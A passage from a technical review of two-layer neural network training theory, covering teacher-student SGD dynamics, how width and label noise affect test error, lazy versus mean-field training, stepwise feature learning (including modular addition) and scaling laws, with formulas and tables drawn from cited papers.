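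Extra width also does little to shorten the initial plateau, where each overlap grows independently. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* scales the learning rate in proportion to K, which was close to optimal in its numerical tests. The drop in loss then grows like e^(16t/M), at a rate that does not depend on the number of students. Width changes only the factor in front, because a wider network is more likely to contain a neuron that starts with a larger overlap. With three teachers and starting overlaps of about 0.01, the paper's formula implies that an infinitely wide student escapes only about 7% earlier than a student with three neurons. For this stage, training one neuron gives a good estimate of how long the whole network takes.

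Z does not determine where each neuron ends up, because the solutions with the same Z form a continuous family, even when there are as many students as teachers (K = M). For perpendicular teachers of equal length, this family has KM − M(M + 1)/2 dimensions. With three teachers, that is 3 dimensions for three students and 12 for six. The paper shows that training converges to the solution closest to the starting weights.

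With one teacher and two students, for instance, the students' overlaps with the teacher keep their initial ratio. If the overlaps start at 0.01 and 0.02, both students align with the teacher, and the second ends up twice as long as the first. With several teachers, a student generally ends up as a mixture of them.

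## What do these models show about generalisation?

In a teacher-student model, the population loss is the student's error on new inputs, so the equations that describe training also give the test error at every moment. If the teacher is noiseless and gradient flow runs on the population loss, a student that reaches zero loss generalises perfectly. But with label noise and limited data, extra student neurons can raise the test error, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the behaviour of a neuron trained alone predicts only some of these effects.

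### Calculating the test error

Take one erf student and one erf teacher, both with weight vectors of length one and output weights of 1. If their overlap is m, the formula for the average product of two erf neurons gives

L = 1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(m/2).

For a student of length one, the test error is 0.333 at m = 0, 0.172 at m = 0.5 and 0 at m = 1, where m is the cosine of the angle between student and teacher. A student that outputs zero on every input has an error of 0.167, so the length-one student does better only when it is within about 59° of the teacher.

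To follow the error during training, we need the overlaps as functions of time. For one-pass SGD with step size η/d, each example changes w_j by

(η/d) a_j (e + noise) σ'(w_j·x) x,  e = f*(x) − f(x).

The inner product of this change with v_n gives the change in R_jn. The change in Q_jl also contains the product of two updates, which is proportional to η²‖x‖²/d². Because ‖x‖² is close to d, this product is of order η²/d. The other changes are of order η/d, so the product is negligible in high dimension only if η is small.

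Let s² be the variance of the label noise, and let each example advance time by η/d. As d goes to infinity, the overlaps follow

dR_jn/dt = a_j E[e σ'(w_j·x) (v_n·x)]

dQ_jl/dt = a_j E[e σ'(w_j·x) (w_l·x)] + a_l E[e σ'(w_l·x) (w_j·x)] + η a_j a_l E[(e² + s²) σ'(w_j·x) σ'(w_l·x)].

If SGD also trains the output weights at the same rate, they follow da_j/dt = E[e σ(w_j·x)]. For fixed output weights, these are the closed equations Saad and Solla derived in 1995. For smooth, bounded activations, Goldt and colleagues proved that over a fixed training time the overlaps in one-pass SGD differ from the solution of these equations by order 1/√d. With 784 inputs, the test error in a single run already followed the predicted curve closely.

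The last term in the equation for Q is the only place where label noise enters, and it vanishes in gradient flow. Without it, the equations for one erf student and a teacher of length one are

dR/dt = 2/(π(1 + Q)) · [(1 + Q − R²)/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − R/√(1 + 2Q)]

dQ/dt = 4/(π(1 + Q)) · [R/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − Q/√(1 + 2Q)].

Both are zero at R = Q = 1, where the student equals the teacher. With a small learning rate and label noise, the resting point moves to R = 1 + ¾ηs² and Q = 1 + 2ηs². The student's weight vector is then slightly longer than the teacher's and points in a slightly different direction. For η = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the angle between them is 1.8° and the test error is 0.00018.

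### Extra neurons and label noise

Suppose SGD trains only the first layer, all output weights are 1, and the M teachers are perpendicular. For erf networks with K ≥ M and a small learning rate, Goldt and colleagues find a final test error of

(ηs²/2π) · (K − M + M/√3).

The error grows linearly with the number of surplus student neurons. With two teacher neurons, a five-neuron student network ends training with 3.6 times the error of a two-neuron one. Each matched neuron contributes the same error as a single neuron trained alone on one teacher neuron, and each surplus neuron contributes the same error as a single neuron trained alone on a teacher with zero weights. Summing these single-neuron errors therefore gives the error of the whole network here.

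A standard small-step calculation shows where the two contributions come from. Near a perfect solution, noise keeps moving the weights at random while the gradient pulls them back, and the balance leaves an error of

(ηs²/4) Σ_j a_j² E[σ'(w_j·x)²].

A neuron passes on more noise where its activation is steep. The erf activation is steepest at zero, so a surplus neuron with almost no weight adds 1.7 times as much error as a matched one.

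The factor a_j² explains why training both layers changes the result. In one of Goldt and colleagues' experiments, with two erf teachers and five students, two students aligned with one teacher and three with the other. Each group's output weights summed to roughly its teacher's output weight, so the group averaged several noisy estimates of the same neuron. If K students share one teacher equally, each has an output weight of 1/K, and the sum of the squares is also 1/K, so the final error falls as the student network widens.

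Goldt and colleagues found in experiments that width made no difference for ReLU and linear networks trained in both layers. They suggest that these neurons do not specialise in the way needed for averaging. The formula above gives another way to see this result. From small starting weights, gradient flow keeps a_j² close to ‖w_j‖², so when several neurons share one teacher, the squares of their output weights add up to the teacher's size, however many there are.

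The table applies the formula to a single teacher neuron of size one, with errors in units of ηs².

| Activation | Layers trained | One student | Four students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| erf | first only | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| erf | both | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| ReLU | first only | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| ReLU | both | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| linear | first only | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| linear | both | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The linear case shows most clearly that the extra error does not come from a richer set of functions, because four linear neurons can represent exactly the same functions as one. With fixed output weights, each example changes the incoming weights of all four neurons, so the network behaves like one neuron with four times the learning rate.

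When only the first layer was trained, generalisation error still grew with the student's width after several changes to the experiment. Weight decay did not help wide students, small batches made no difference, and images of handwritten digits gave the same curve as Gaussian inputs. Reducing the learning rate to 1/K limited the growth but did not remove it. But when SGD reused small training sets, the best student had more neurons than the teacher.

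Training both layers does not guarantee the best available averaging either, because large erf students sometimes stayed on a plateau for a long time with their neurons unevenly divided among the teachers. Population gradient flow has no noise term, so every entry in the table would be zero.

### Learning rate, width and dimension together

If the student's output is an average over neurons instead of a sum, each output weight is 1/K, and widening the network reduces the effect of noise even when the output weights are fixed. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* works out what happens when the learning rate and the width both change with d. The outcome depends on the ratio η/K:

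- If η/K shrinks as d grows, the noise term vanishes and the excess error goes to zero. Training then needs on the order of dK/η examples, so suppressing noise costs data.
- If η/K stays constant, an error proportional to the noise remains.
- If η/K grows, but more slowly than √d, noise dominates. The student's weights still change, but their overlaps with the teacher stay at their starting values.

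For faster growth, the paper's theorem no longer guarantees that the overlaps follow differential equations at all.

Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) show in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* that the same equations cover small steps, high dimension and large width, as long as η/(Kd) is small. With small steps, dimension affects the dynamics only through the starting overlaps. In their simulations, networks with 5, 10 and 50 inputs that started from identical overlaps had nearly the same test-error curve, apart from small fluctuations at the end.

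For a very wide student, each neuron can be described by its M overlaps with the teachers and the squared length of the part of its weights perpendicular to all of them. In high dimension, these perpendicular parts hardly overlap with each other and largely cancel in the average. A network with 1,000 student neurons and five teacher neurons can then be described with 6,000 numbers instead of about half a million. The approximation error is of order 1/√K + 1/√d at a fixed time, but the bound grows exponentially with training time, as in the standard mean-field arguments.

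This simplification requires the teacher to stay narrow. When both networks widen in proportion to d, the teacher's neurons span a large part of the input space. Zhou and colleagues can still predict the test error up to the specialisation plateau from a few averages over all the overlaps. For ReLU networks of equal width, scaled so that the output has a fixed variance, their formula gives an average test error of 0.341 at a random start and 0.011 on the plateau. The student has then removed 97% of its initial error, although a typical student-teacher overlap is still only about 1/√d. A low test error is therefore weak evidence that a network has recovered the teacher's neurons. Studying one neuron in isolation could not show this, because it takes many student neurons together to produce such a fit.

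### How much data a wide quadratic student needs

So far, each training step has used a new example, which kept the student from memorising its training data. In *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (2020), Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová asked how many fixed, noiseless examples are needed to rule out memorisation in quadratic networks with at least as many student neurons as input dimensions.

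The training error, like the population loss, is a convex function of the student's matrix Z. When K ≥ d, gradient flow from a random start provably always reaches zero training error. Whether the student has learned the teacher then depends on whether the teacher's matrix Z* is the only one that fits the data.

A general symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so one might expect to need that many examples. But Z is a sum of squares and has no negative eigenvalues. If the teacher has M neurons, the difference Z − Z* can have at most M negative eigenvalues. By counting the numbers needed to describe such a difference, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimate that the teacher becomes the only solution at

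n = d(M + 1) − M(M + 1)/2,

for M < d. With 100 inputs, this is 199 examples for one teacher neuron and 394 for three, compared with 5,050 for an arbitrary symmetric matrix. In high dimension the threshold is about (M + 1)d.

The proof of the threshold covers only M = 1. With fewer than 2d examples, solutions other than the teacher exist with probability approaching 1. With more than 2d, the probability that the teacher is the only solution stays above zero, but the theorem does not show that it approaches 1. For larger M, the threshold comes from a heuristic count, which agreed with simulations using 4, 8 and 16 inputs.

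Extra neurons greatly reduce the number of examples needed in this problem. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite simulations in which gradient descent on a single quadratic neuron needed about 7d examples to learn a single teacher from a random start. The wide student needs about 2d, so someone who studied only the single neuron would overestimate the wide student's data requirement more than threefold. The wide student's advantage comes from the shape of the training loss, since the single neuron can stop at bad solutions that the wide network does not have. Approximate message passing, another algorithm, needs only about 1.13d examples, so the wide student is not extracting more information than any other method could.

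The result depends on the labels being exactly the teacher's output. If the labels also contain noise, a student that reaches zero training error has fitted the noise too.

### Learning the signal first and the noise later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study a network trained on labels that depend on one direction of the input, plus noise. Gradient flow trains both layers on n fixed examples while keeping each first-layer weight vector at length one. The output is an average over K neurons, and n is proportional to Kd, the number of first-layer weights. In their main example, n = 0.3Kd, so the network has more than enough weights to fit every noisy label.

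From output weights that start at a moderate size, independent of K, training goes through three stages:

| Time | Training error | Test error | Average size of output weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| of order 1 | falls | falls with it | of order 1 |
| between 1 and K | falls slowly | roughly constant | grows, but stays well below √K |
| of order K and later | falls to zero | rises | reaches order √K |

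In the last stage the network loses the direction it had learned. Its test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

A rough calculation for one neuron explains why overfitting starts so late. The signal contributes to the neuron's gradient in a consistent direction across all n examples. The noise has no consistent direction, so its contribution is smaller by a factor of about √(d/n), even for the neuron best positioned to fit it. Since n is proportional to Kd, this factor is of order 1/√K. Once the network has fitted the signal, only the noise's contribution remains, and the output weights grow at a rate of order 1/√K.

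The output weights must also grow large to fit the noise. To fit it, the neurons must produce different patterns on different examples, so their contributions add up like random numbers. The average of K such contributions is typically 1/√K times the size of one output weight. Fitting noise of order 1 therefore requires output weights of order √K. At a growth rate of 1/√K, they take a time of order K to reach that size.

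Wider networks thus start to overfit later, which is the opposite of what a count of parameters suggests. They also leave more time for early stopping, which means ending training before the training error reaches its minimum. Between times of order 1 and order K, the network has learned the signal and the gap between training and test error is still small.

A large starting scale can remove this protection. If the output weights start at order √K, they are already large enough to fit the noise without a long period of growth. Montanari and Urbani therefore find a bias towards simple functions only when the starting weights are small enough.

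The one-neuron calculation gives the time scale, but overfitting needs the whole network. With K = 1,000 and n = 0.3Kd, there are 300 examples per input dimension. A single neuron has only d weights, so it could fit little of the noise, and its excess error would be of order s²/300. A thousand neurons can together fit all of the noise, with each contributing a little.

Montanari and Urbani's equations are exact for a modified model. This model replaces each example's error, viewed as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. The results match simulations of real networks well, and two simpler theorems support the overall picture, but the full three-stage description has not been proved for the original network.

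### Networks that never fit the noise

With much more data, the last stage may not happen at all. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse noisy labels from a linear teacher, y = β·x + noise. They prove that if n is at least of order d³ log d and the starting weights are small, gradient flow stops at a simple function whatever the network's width, even when the network has enough neurons to fit every label.

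Early alignment causes this, and its directions depend on averages over the training data. With many examples, these averages are typically within order √(d log n/n) of their population values. For this teacher, only two directions then remain, one close to β and one close to −β.

Neurons with positive output weights gather around the first direction, and those with negative output weights gather around the second. Each group is active on its own half of the inputs, then trains like a single neuron until it reaches the ordinary least-squares fit to the examples in that half. By then no neuron responds to just a few examples, so the network cannot reduce the remaining training error. Its excess test error is of order d/n and vanishes as the dataset grows.

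In Boursier and Flammarion's earlier three-point example, early alignment left the neurons pointing in too few directions to fit the data well. Here, alignment also reduces the number of directions, but the part of the labels that the aligned neurons cannot fit is noise, so the reduction improves generalisation.

The proof excludes inputs that are nearly perpendicular to β. The experiments drop this restriction and use ordinary Gaussian inputs with d = 5 and 10,000 neurons. With 500 examples, the trained network fitted every label, and 69% of its neurons pointed more than about 26° away from the least-squares direction or its opposite. From around 3,000 examples, the network no longer fitted every label. A shortage of parameters cannot explain this, because the network had 60,000 weights. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons were within 26°, and the test error was only slightly above that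 of least squares. A few neurons that had not aligned early on later fitted some individual examples.

This is consistent with Montanari and Urbani's result that the training error eventually reaches zero. They let d grow with n/d fixed before they make the network wide, so their number of examples is far below d³. The two results suggest that more data can prevent overfitting permanently rather than just delay it, at least for ReLU networks with small starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion saw similar behaviour with GeLU, with the Adam optimiser and with a more complicated teacher, but there is no general proof. Their threshold is also very high for such a small input dimension.

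Studying a single neuron would have been enough to predict much of the final function, because each group of neurons acts as one neuron fitted to half the data. It would not have explained why thousands of other neurons fail to fit the noise, which depends on all of them losing their separate directions before they grow.

### Mean-field and lazy training

The scale of the output determines how far the neurons in a wide network have to move during training. Suppose the output is a sum over K neurons divided by √K, with neurons and output weights of order 1. If every neuron changes by a small amount δ in a coordinated way, the output changes by about √K·δ. A network with 10,000 neurons can therefore change its output by order 1 while each neuron moves by about 0.01. This is the lazy regime, in which the network combines the random features it started with. In the mean-field scaling, which divides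 the sum by K, neurons have to move by order 1, so they can turn towards the teacher.

Lazy networks fit training data easily, but in high dimension random features represent a function of one hidden direction inefficiently. Zhou and colleagues note that from on the order of d² examples, a kernel method learns exactly the degree-1 and degree-2 parts of the labels. This is enough to reach a test error of 0.011 for their wide ReLU teacher, but it does not help with a single teacher neuron with activation h₃, which has neither part. One-pass SGD can align a single neuron with this teacher using about the same number of examples, provided the neuron starts with a positive overlap.

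The advantage of moving neurons depends on the target. It is small when low-degree terms account for most of the labels, and large when the labels depend on a few directions in a complicated way. Even a single neuron shows the second case clearly, because training it means finding a direction.

*Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* stresses that the plateau in the loss before specialisation is completely different from lazy training. The two can look alike because an erf network on the plateau is close to a linear function. But its neurons have already moved a long way and can still separate and learn the teacher, whereas a lazy network keeps its original features.

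Wide networks can also start in the mean-field regime and later lose its advantages, as feature unlearning in Montanari and Urbani's model shows. It would be useful to know whether neurons trained separately against a fixed background overfit in the same way. Vaintrob and Greenspan's experiment, described earlier, does not answer this because it used unlimited data, and the theory in their post concerns Bayesian learning, not gradient flow.

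## What do they show about which features are learned, and in what order?

When training starts from small weights, the loss often has long plateaus separated by sudden drops. At each drop the network learns a feature, such as the direction of one teacher neuron. Neurons whose weights are still small train almost independently of each other, so single-neuron equations can often predict which feature the network will learn next and roughly when. These equations cannot describe the whole run, because the neurons that have already grown continue to interact and change what is left to learn.

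### Small neurons alone, large neurons together

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this picture into an algorithm that approximates gradient flow in two-layer networks. They call a neuron dormant while its weights are close to zero and active once it contributes noticeably to the output. The residual r(x) is the target minus the combined output of the active neurons. Each dormant neuron has a utility,

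U = E[r(x) · a σ(w·x)],

evaluated with the neuron's weights (w, a) rescaled to length one. It measures how strongly the neuron's output correlates with whatever the active neurons have not yet explained. Before any neuron is active, the residual is the target itself, and climbing the utility is the same as descending the correlation loss.

For a ReLU neuron with both layers trained, the length ℓ of (w, a) follows

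dℓ/dt = 2Uℓ, which gives ℓ(t) = ℓ(0) exp(2 ∫ U dt).

The speed at which the neuron turns does not depend on ℓ. If it starts small enough, it therefore settles near a peak of its utility, as in early alignment, long before it affects the output. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Hold the active neurons fixed. Let each dormant neuron turn uphill on its own utility, and add up its growth. Stop when one of them reaches length one.
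2. Make that neuron active, and run gradient flow on all the active neurons together until the loss stops falling. Then compute the new residual and return to step 1.

Dormant neurons keep the direction and length they have reached, so a neuron that nearly activated in one round starts the next round closer to activating. An active neuron can also shrink back to almost zero and become dormant again. The algorithm ends when no dormant neurons remain or the network is at a local minimum.

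### A worked example

The simplest case is a diagonal linear network, f(x) = Σ u_i v_i x_i, in which each neuron receives only one input coordinate. For example, the target could be 2x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5.

The pull on a dormant neuron is the covariance between its input and the residual. It starts at 2.5 for neuron 1 and 2 for neuron 2. If the weights start at a tiny scale α, a neuron becomes active when its pull, added up over time, reaches ln(1/α). With time measured in units of ln(1/α), neuron 1 becomes active at 1/2.5 = 0.4.

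By then neuron 2 has covered 80% of the distance, and if it were training alone, it would finish at time 0.5. But neuron 1 now grows to 2.5x₁, the best prediction of the labels from x₁ alone. The coefficient is 2.5 because x₁ also carries some information about x₂. The pull on neuron 2 drops from 2 to 0.75, so the last 20% takes another 0.27 units of time.

| Time, in units of ln(1/α) | Active neurons | Network's output | Loss |
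| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 2.5x₁ | 0.375 |
| 0.67 | 1 and 2 | 2x₁ + x₂ | 0 |

For α equal to one millionth, the jumps come at times of about 5.5 and 9.2. Single-neuron training predicts the correct order here, but it gives the wrong time for neuron 2 and the wrong final size for neuron 1.

For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues prove that as α goes to zero, their algorithm produces the same sequence of jumps as gradient flow, which Pesme and Flammarion had worked out earlier. In fully connected linear networks, mixing the hidden neurons together can leave the network's function unchanged, so Kunin and colleagues follow orthogonal directions in the weights instead of individual neurons. They conjecture that the network learns these directions one at a time, and their simulations are consistent with this.

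### Modular addition

One application is to modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock face. On a clock with 20 hours, 15 + 8 = 3. Researchers who reverse-engineer trained networks have studied this task closely because the networks learn to represent numbers using waves of particular frequencies. Kunin and colleagues explain where these waves come from and in what order they appear.

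The network receives each number as a template, a list of p values, shifted by that number of places. Given the template shifted by a and the template shifted by b, it must output the template shifted by a + b. Each neuron adds a weighted sum of one input to a weighted sum of the other, squares the result and multiplies it by a vector of output weights.

Any template is a sum of cosine waves. The dormant neurons' utility is highest when all of a neuron's weights form waves at the template's strongest frequency, and the utility has no other local maxima. A dormant neuron that trains long enough on this utility will therefore pick out that frequency from almost any starting direction.

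One neuron at the right frequency cannot do the task, because squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b gives unwanted waves in a − b, 2a and 2b as well as the desired wave in a + b. Six neurons with suitably spread phases can cancel the unwanted waves. Once such a group has fitted its frequency, the utility keeps the same form but no longer includes that frequency, and the remaining neurons learn the next strongest one.

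In one example, p is 20 and the template contains three frequencies with amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The highest available utility is proportional to the cube of the amplitude, so a dormant neuron of a given size grows eight times more slowly at each new frequency. A network of 18 neurons, six for each frequency, learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its training closely matched a numerical run of the algorithm.

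The calculation assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once, although the algorithm activates them one by one. The ordering also depends on the frequencies having unequal amplitudes. In the common one-hot encoding, the template is a single 1 among zeros, so every frequency has the same amplitude. The utility is then equal for all frequencies, and the random initialization determines which is learned first.

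Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm covers only two-layer networks and that they have no general proof that it matches gradient flow. They also note that many practical loss curves have no visible steps, so the theory may apply only in some regimes.

### A proof for ReLU networks

Town, Lewis and colleagues proved in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (May 2026) that a ReLU network can learn in exactly this stepwise way. Their n training inputs are orthogonal unit vectors, the labels are arbitrary non-zero numbers, and both layers start at the same small scale α.

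Each neuron can help only with examples on which it starts out active and whose labels have the same sign as its output weight. The strength of its pull is

(1/n) √(Σ y_i²),

where the sum runs over those of its examples that the network has not yet fitted. As in the diagonal network, a neuron becomes active when its pull, added up over time, reaches ln(1/α). It then jumps to the size at which it fits all its remaining examples. The neurons that were already active stay where they are, and the newly fitted examples stop pulling on the dormant ones. As α goes to zero, gradient flow converges to this sequence of jumps, so anyone who knows the starting weights can calculate the loss curve without training the network. In a simulation with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the calculated times.

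Width affects which features the network learns. At the start, a neuron is active on a random half of the examples, so each jump fits about half of the remaining examples with one sign of label, and about log n jumps are enough to fit all n examples. But a network whose width is exponential in n is likely to contain one neuron active on every positive example and another active on every negative one. These two neurons grow first, and training finishes in two jumps.

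The narrower network's solution is not much more complicated than the best possible one. For labels of 1 and −1, Town and colleagues prove that the sum of its squared weights is, with high probability, at most five times the minimum needed to fit the data. If every jump fits exactly half of what remains, the factor is about 2.4.

Orthogonal inputs simplify the interaction between neurons, because a growing neuron can affect the others only by fitting examples they would otherwise fit. The result is still the first full proof of stepwise learning for ReLU networks, and the paper leaves clustered or weakly correlated inputs to future work.

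### One degree at a time

A network can also learn in steps when the target has only one direction. Suppose the labels are φ(v·x), where φ differs from the student's activation. A single student neuron could find v but could not reproduce φ, so fitting φ takes many neurons. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* conjectures that a very wide network learns the Hermite components of φ in order of degree, provided the output weights train much faster than the input weights.

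Let the output weights train 1/ε times as fast, and let b₁ and c₁ be the degree-1 coefficients of the student's activation and of φ. A lone neuron explains when the degree-1 part arrives. In high dimension its overlap m with the teacher starts near zero, and the teacher term gives

da/dt = b₁c₁ m/ε,  dm/dt = b₁c₁ a.

Each variable drives the other, so both grow like e^{λt} with λ = b₁c₁/√ε. The neuron's contribution to the degree-1 part is proportional to the product a·m, which starts to grow from a size of about √ε. It reaches order 1 at

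t = √ε ln(1/ε) / (4b₁c₁).

At that point the overlap m is only about ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, a typical neuron is still about 84° from the teacher direction v, and a large output weight compensates for the small overlap. The network has therefore learned the linear part of the target without any neuron pointing close to v.

According to the conjecture, the network learns the degree-k component of the target function at a time proportional to ε^(1/(2k)) for k ≥ 2. The next table uses 1 for all the unknown constants.

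| Part of the target | Time scale | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| constant | ε | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹² |
| degree 1 | ¼ √ε ln(1/ε) | 0.023 | 0.000007 |
| degree 2 | ε^(1/4) | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| degree 3 | ε^(1/6) | 0.22 | 0.010 |
| degree 4 | ε^(1/8) | 0.32 | 0.032 |

Even when the output weights train 10,000 times faster than the hidden-layer weights, the network learns the components of degrees 2 to 4 at times within about a factor of three of each other. Clearly separated steps need an extreme difference in speed between the layers, which ordinary training does not have.

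None of these times depends on the input dimension, because each learned component moves the neurons away from zero overlap and so helps them learn the next. Targets with a leap exponent of 1 are easy for a similar reason. The predicted order fails if φ has no constant or degree-1 part, and according to the paper, it probably also fails whenever any other component is missing. The student also cannot learn a component whose degree is missing from its own activation.

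In July 2026, Gerbelot and Mourrat proved the first part of this conjecture in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*. They showed that gradient flow learns the constant and degree-1 parts within the predicted times for an infinitely wide network in infinite dimension, with all Hermite coefficients positive. They also showed that the constant in the degree-1 formula is correct.

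Degree 2 turned out to be harder because the components that the network has already learned still matter, as Gerbelot and Mourrat show. The original calculation assumed they did not and ignored them. While the neurons learn degree 2, their average output weight and the average of a·m must both stay fixed, or the network would lose the parts it has already fitted. In simulations, a small fraction of neurons grew very large while the rest adjusted to compensate. Training a single neuron on the degree-2 part alone would not reveal this. The predicted time scales for degree 2 and above remain unproved.

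### Starting from weights of ordinary size

Most of these results rely on tiny starting weights, which keep the neurons independent for a long time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* that learning can still proceed in steps when the weights start larger. Their target is a sum of r perpendicular teacher neurons with an even activation, such as |z|. The student's weight vectors start with a length of about 1, and its neurons interact from the beginning.

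The shares below are for |z| and r = 20, and the times leave out logarithmic factors.

| Part of the target | Share of the labels' mean square | Time to learn | What it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mean | 97.2% | about 1/r | nothing about directions |
| degree 2 | 2.4% | about 1 | the space the teachers span |
| degree 4 and above | 0.3% | about r | the individual teachers |

When the teachers all have equal weight, the degree-2 part depends only on the length of the input's projection onto the space they span, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. The information about individual teachers is in the last 0.3% of the loss and takes the longest to learn, so the network recovers the teacher neurons only after nearly all of the loss is gone.

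The neurons also compete, though this would not be visible with small starting weights. The sum of the weight vectors' squared lengths determines the student's mean output, so once the student has fitted the mean, that sum can hardly change, and one neuron can grow only if others shrink. In the degree-2 stage, weight moves from irrelevant directions into the space spanned by the teachers. Later it moves from neurons that lie between teachers to neurons aligned with a single teacher.

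Part of the single-neuron picture still holds under this competition. Fitting the mean speeds up or slows down every neuron's growth by the same factor, so this effect cancels when we compare two neurons. The neuron whose direction correlates better with the rest of the residual still grows relative to the other. But whether it grows in absolute terms, and how fast, depends on the whole network.

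The theorem covers a slightly modified gradient flow with weight decay, in which the neurons' step sizes differ for a short period. It requires at least d³ neurons and slightly more than d³ examples. Far fewer of both are probably enough, because an experiment with 100 inputs, 20 teachers and ordinary gradient descent showed the same stages with 250 neurons and 50,000 examples.

Another way to handle interacting neurons is to follow them in groups. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) studies Gaussian inputs whose label depends on whether the first two coordinates have the same sign. The weights start fairly small, and at first the neurons evolve almost independently. Each turns towards one of four diagonal directions, depending on its starting position and the sign of its output weight. Their growth rates then begin to differ, which makes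 individual neurons hard to follow, so once the neurons interact, the proof follows the four groups, which stay nearly equal in total size.

With about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, the network correctly classifies nearly every input that is not close to the boundary between the classes. However, the bound on its average loss shrinks only like 1/√(ln ln d), which is too slow to be of much use at practical sizes. Inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and these inputs account for most of the loss.

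### How steps add up to a smooth curve

In large models, the loss typically falls as a smooth power law in the amount of training data or computing power, called a neural scaling law. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* shows how this smooth decline can be compatible with stepwise learning, despite the apparent conflict, when the teacher has many neurons of very different importance.

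The teacher neurons are perpendicular and have output weights proportional to 1, 2^(−β), 3^(−β) and so on, with β above ½. The activation is even and has an information exponent k above 2, so each neuron has a long search phase. From very small starting weights, the time for a student to find teacher p is

T_p = 1 / (k(k−2) c_k² a_p m₀^(k−2)),

where a_p is the teacher's output weight and m₀ is the student's starting overlap with it. This is the search time of a lone neuron from earlier, divided by a_p. With k = 4 and 10,000 inputs, a teacher with output weight 1 takes about 1,250 units of time, and one with weight 0.1 takes about 12,500. The transition is sharp. Slightly before T_p the student has learned almost nothing about this teacher, and slightly after it has almost the right direction and size.

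Up to logarithmic factors, the time to learn teacher p grows like p^β, so by time t the network has learned a number of teachers proportional to t^(1/β). The loss is the sum of the squared output weights of the rest. After q teachers it is proportional to q^(1−2β), which gives

L ∝ t^((1−2β)/β).

For β = 1, the loss falls like 1/t. After the student has learned ten teachers, 5.8% of the loss remains, and after a hundred, 0.6%. Learning teacher p removes about 1/p of the remaining loss, which is about 9% for the eleventh teacher but only 1% for the hundredth, so the later steps merge into a smooth curve. For a student with m neurons, the curve flattens at about m^(1−2β) because no neurons are left to learn the remaining teachers.

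Each neuron searches almost as if it were trained alone, but a network trained only on the correlation loss would do very badly. On that loss, a student settles on the teacher with the largest value of a_p m_p^(k−2), where m_p is its starting overlap with teacher p. For k = 4, a teacher with a hundredth of the strongest teacher's weight can attract a student only if the student starts with ten times as much overlap with it as with the strongest teacher. Such students are so rare that an earlier analysis based on the correlation loss needed a super-polynomial number of students. On the squared loss, students that have learned the strong teachers cancel those teachers' pull on the rest, as described earlier. About P log P students are then enough to learn the P most important teachers.

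The theorem requires the number of teacher neurons to be at most a small power of the input dimension. More importantly, the loss follows a power law because the researchers chose teacher weights that follow one. The model explains how sudden steps can produce a smooth curve, but not why the features of real data would follow a power law.

### Neurons that specialise on clusters

With Gaussian inputs, every part of the input space looks alike, but real data often come in groups, and different features may matter in each. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that single neurons can learn such local features. In their theorem, the inputs come from K overlapping Gaussian clusters. Each cluster has its own mean and predictive direction, and all of these directions are perpendicular. The label is h₃ applied to the input's component along its cluster's predictive direction.

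For a lone ReLU neuron, every peak of the correlation with the labels lies in the plane spanned by one cluster's mean and its predictive direction. At each peak, the neuron is about 27° from the line of the predictive direction. Points that mix several clusters are unstable, so almost every neuron ends up with one cluster, and each cluster is equally likely by symmetry. 196 neurons are enough to cover 25 clusters with 99% probability, by the coupon-collector argument.

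To apply this to a real network, they compare each neuron with a copy that starts in the same place and feels only the teacher term. If m neurons start with input weights of length ε and output weights of zero, the gap between a neuron and its copy up to time T is at most

L_T · m ε².

The gap covers both the direction and a rescaled measure of the output weight. Halving the starting length cuts the bound by a factor of four, and doubling the number of neurons doubles it. But L_T can grow exponentially with T, and the neurons take time of order ln(1/ε) to grow large. By then, this growth can outweigh ε². The bound therefore shows which cluster a neuron turns towards early in training, but doesn't guarantee that the neuron keeps that direction once the network's output has grown.

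The experiment with 25 clusters and 4,096 neurons tested fully trained networks. Abedsoltan and colleagues counted a neuron as specialised if the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and one cluster's plane was at least 0.9. They also measured how many specialised neurons got more than half of their squared activation from their own cluster. They tested ReLU, GeLU and two gated activations, ReGLU and SwiGLU. A ReGLU neuron multiplies the ReLU of one weighted sum, the gate, by a second weighted sum. A SwiGLU neuron uses a smooth function in place of the ReLU.

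| Activation | Active neurons | Specialised | Of these, fire mainly on own cluster | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 0.054 |
| GeLU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 0.012 |
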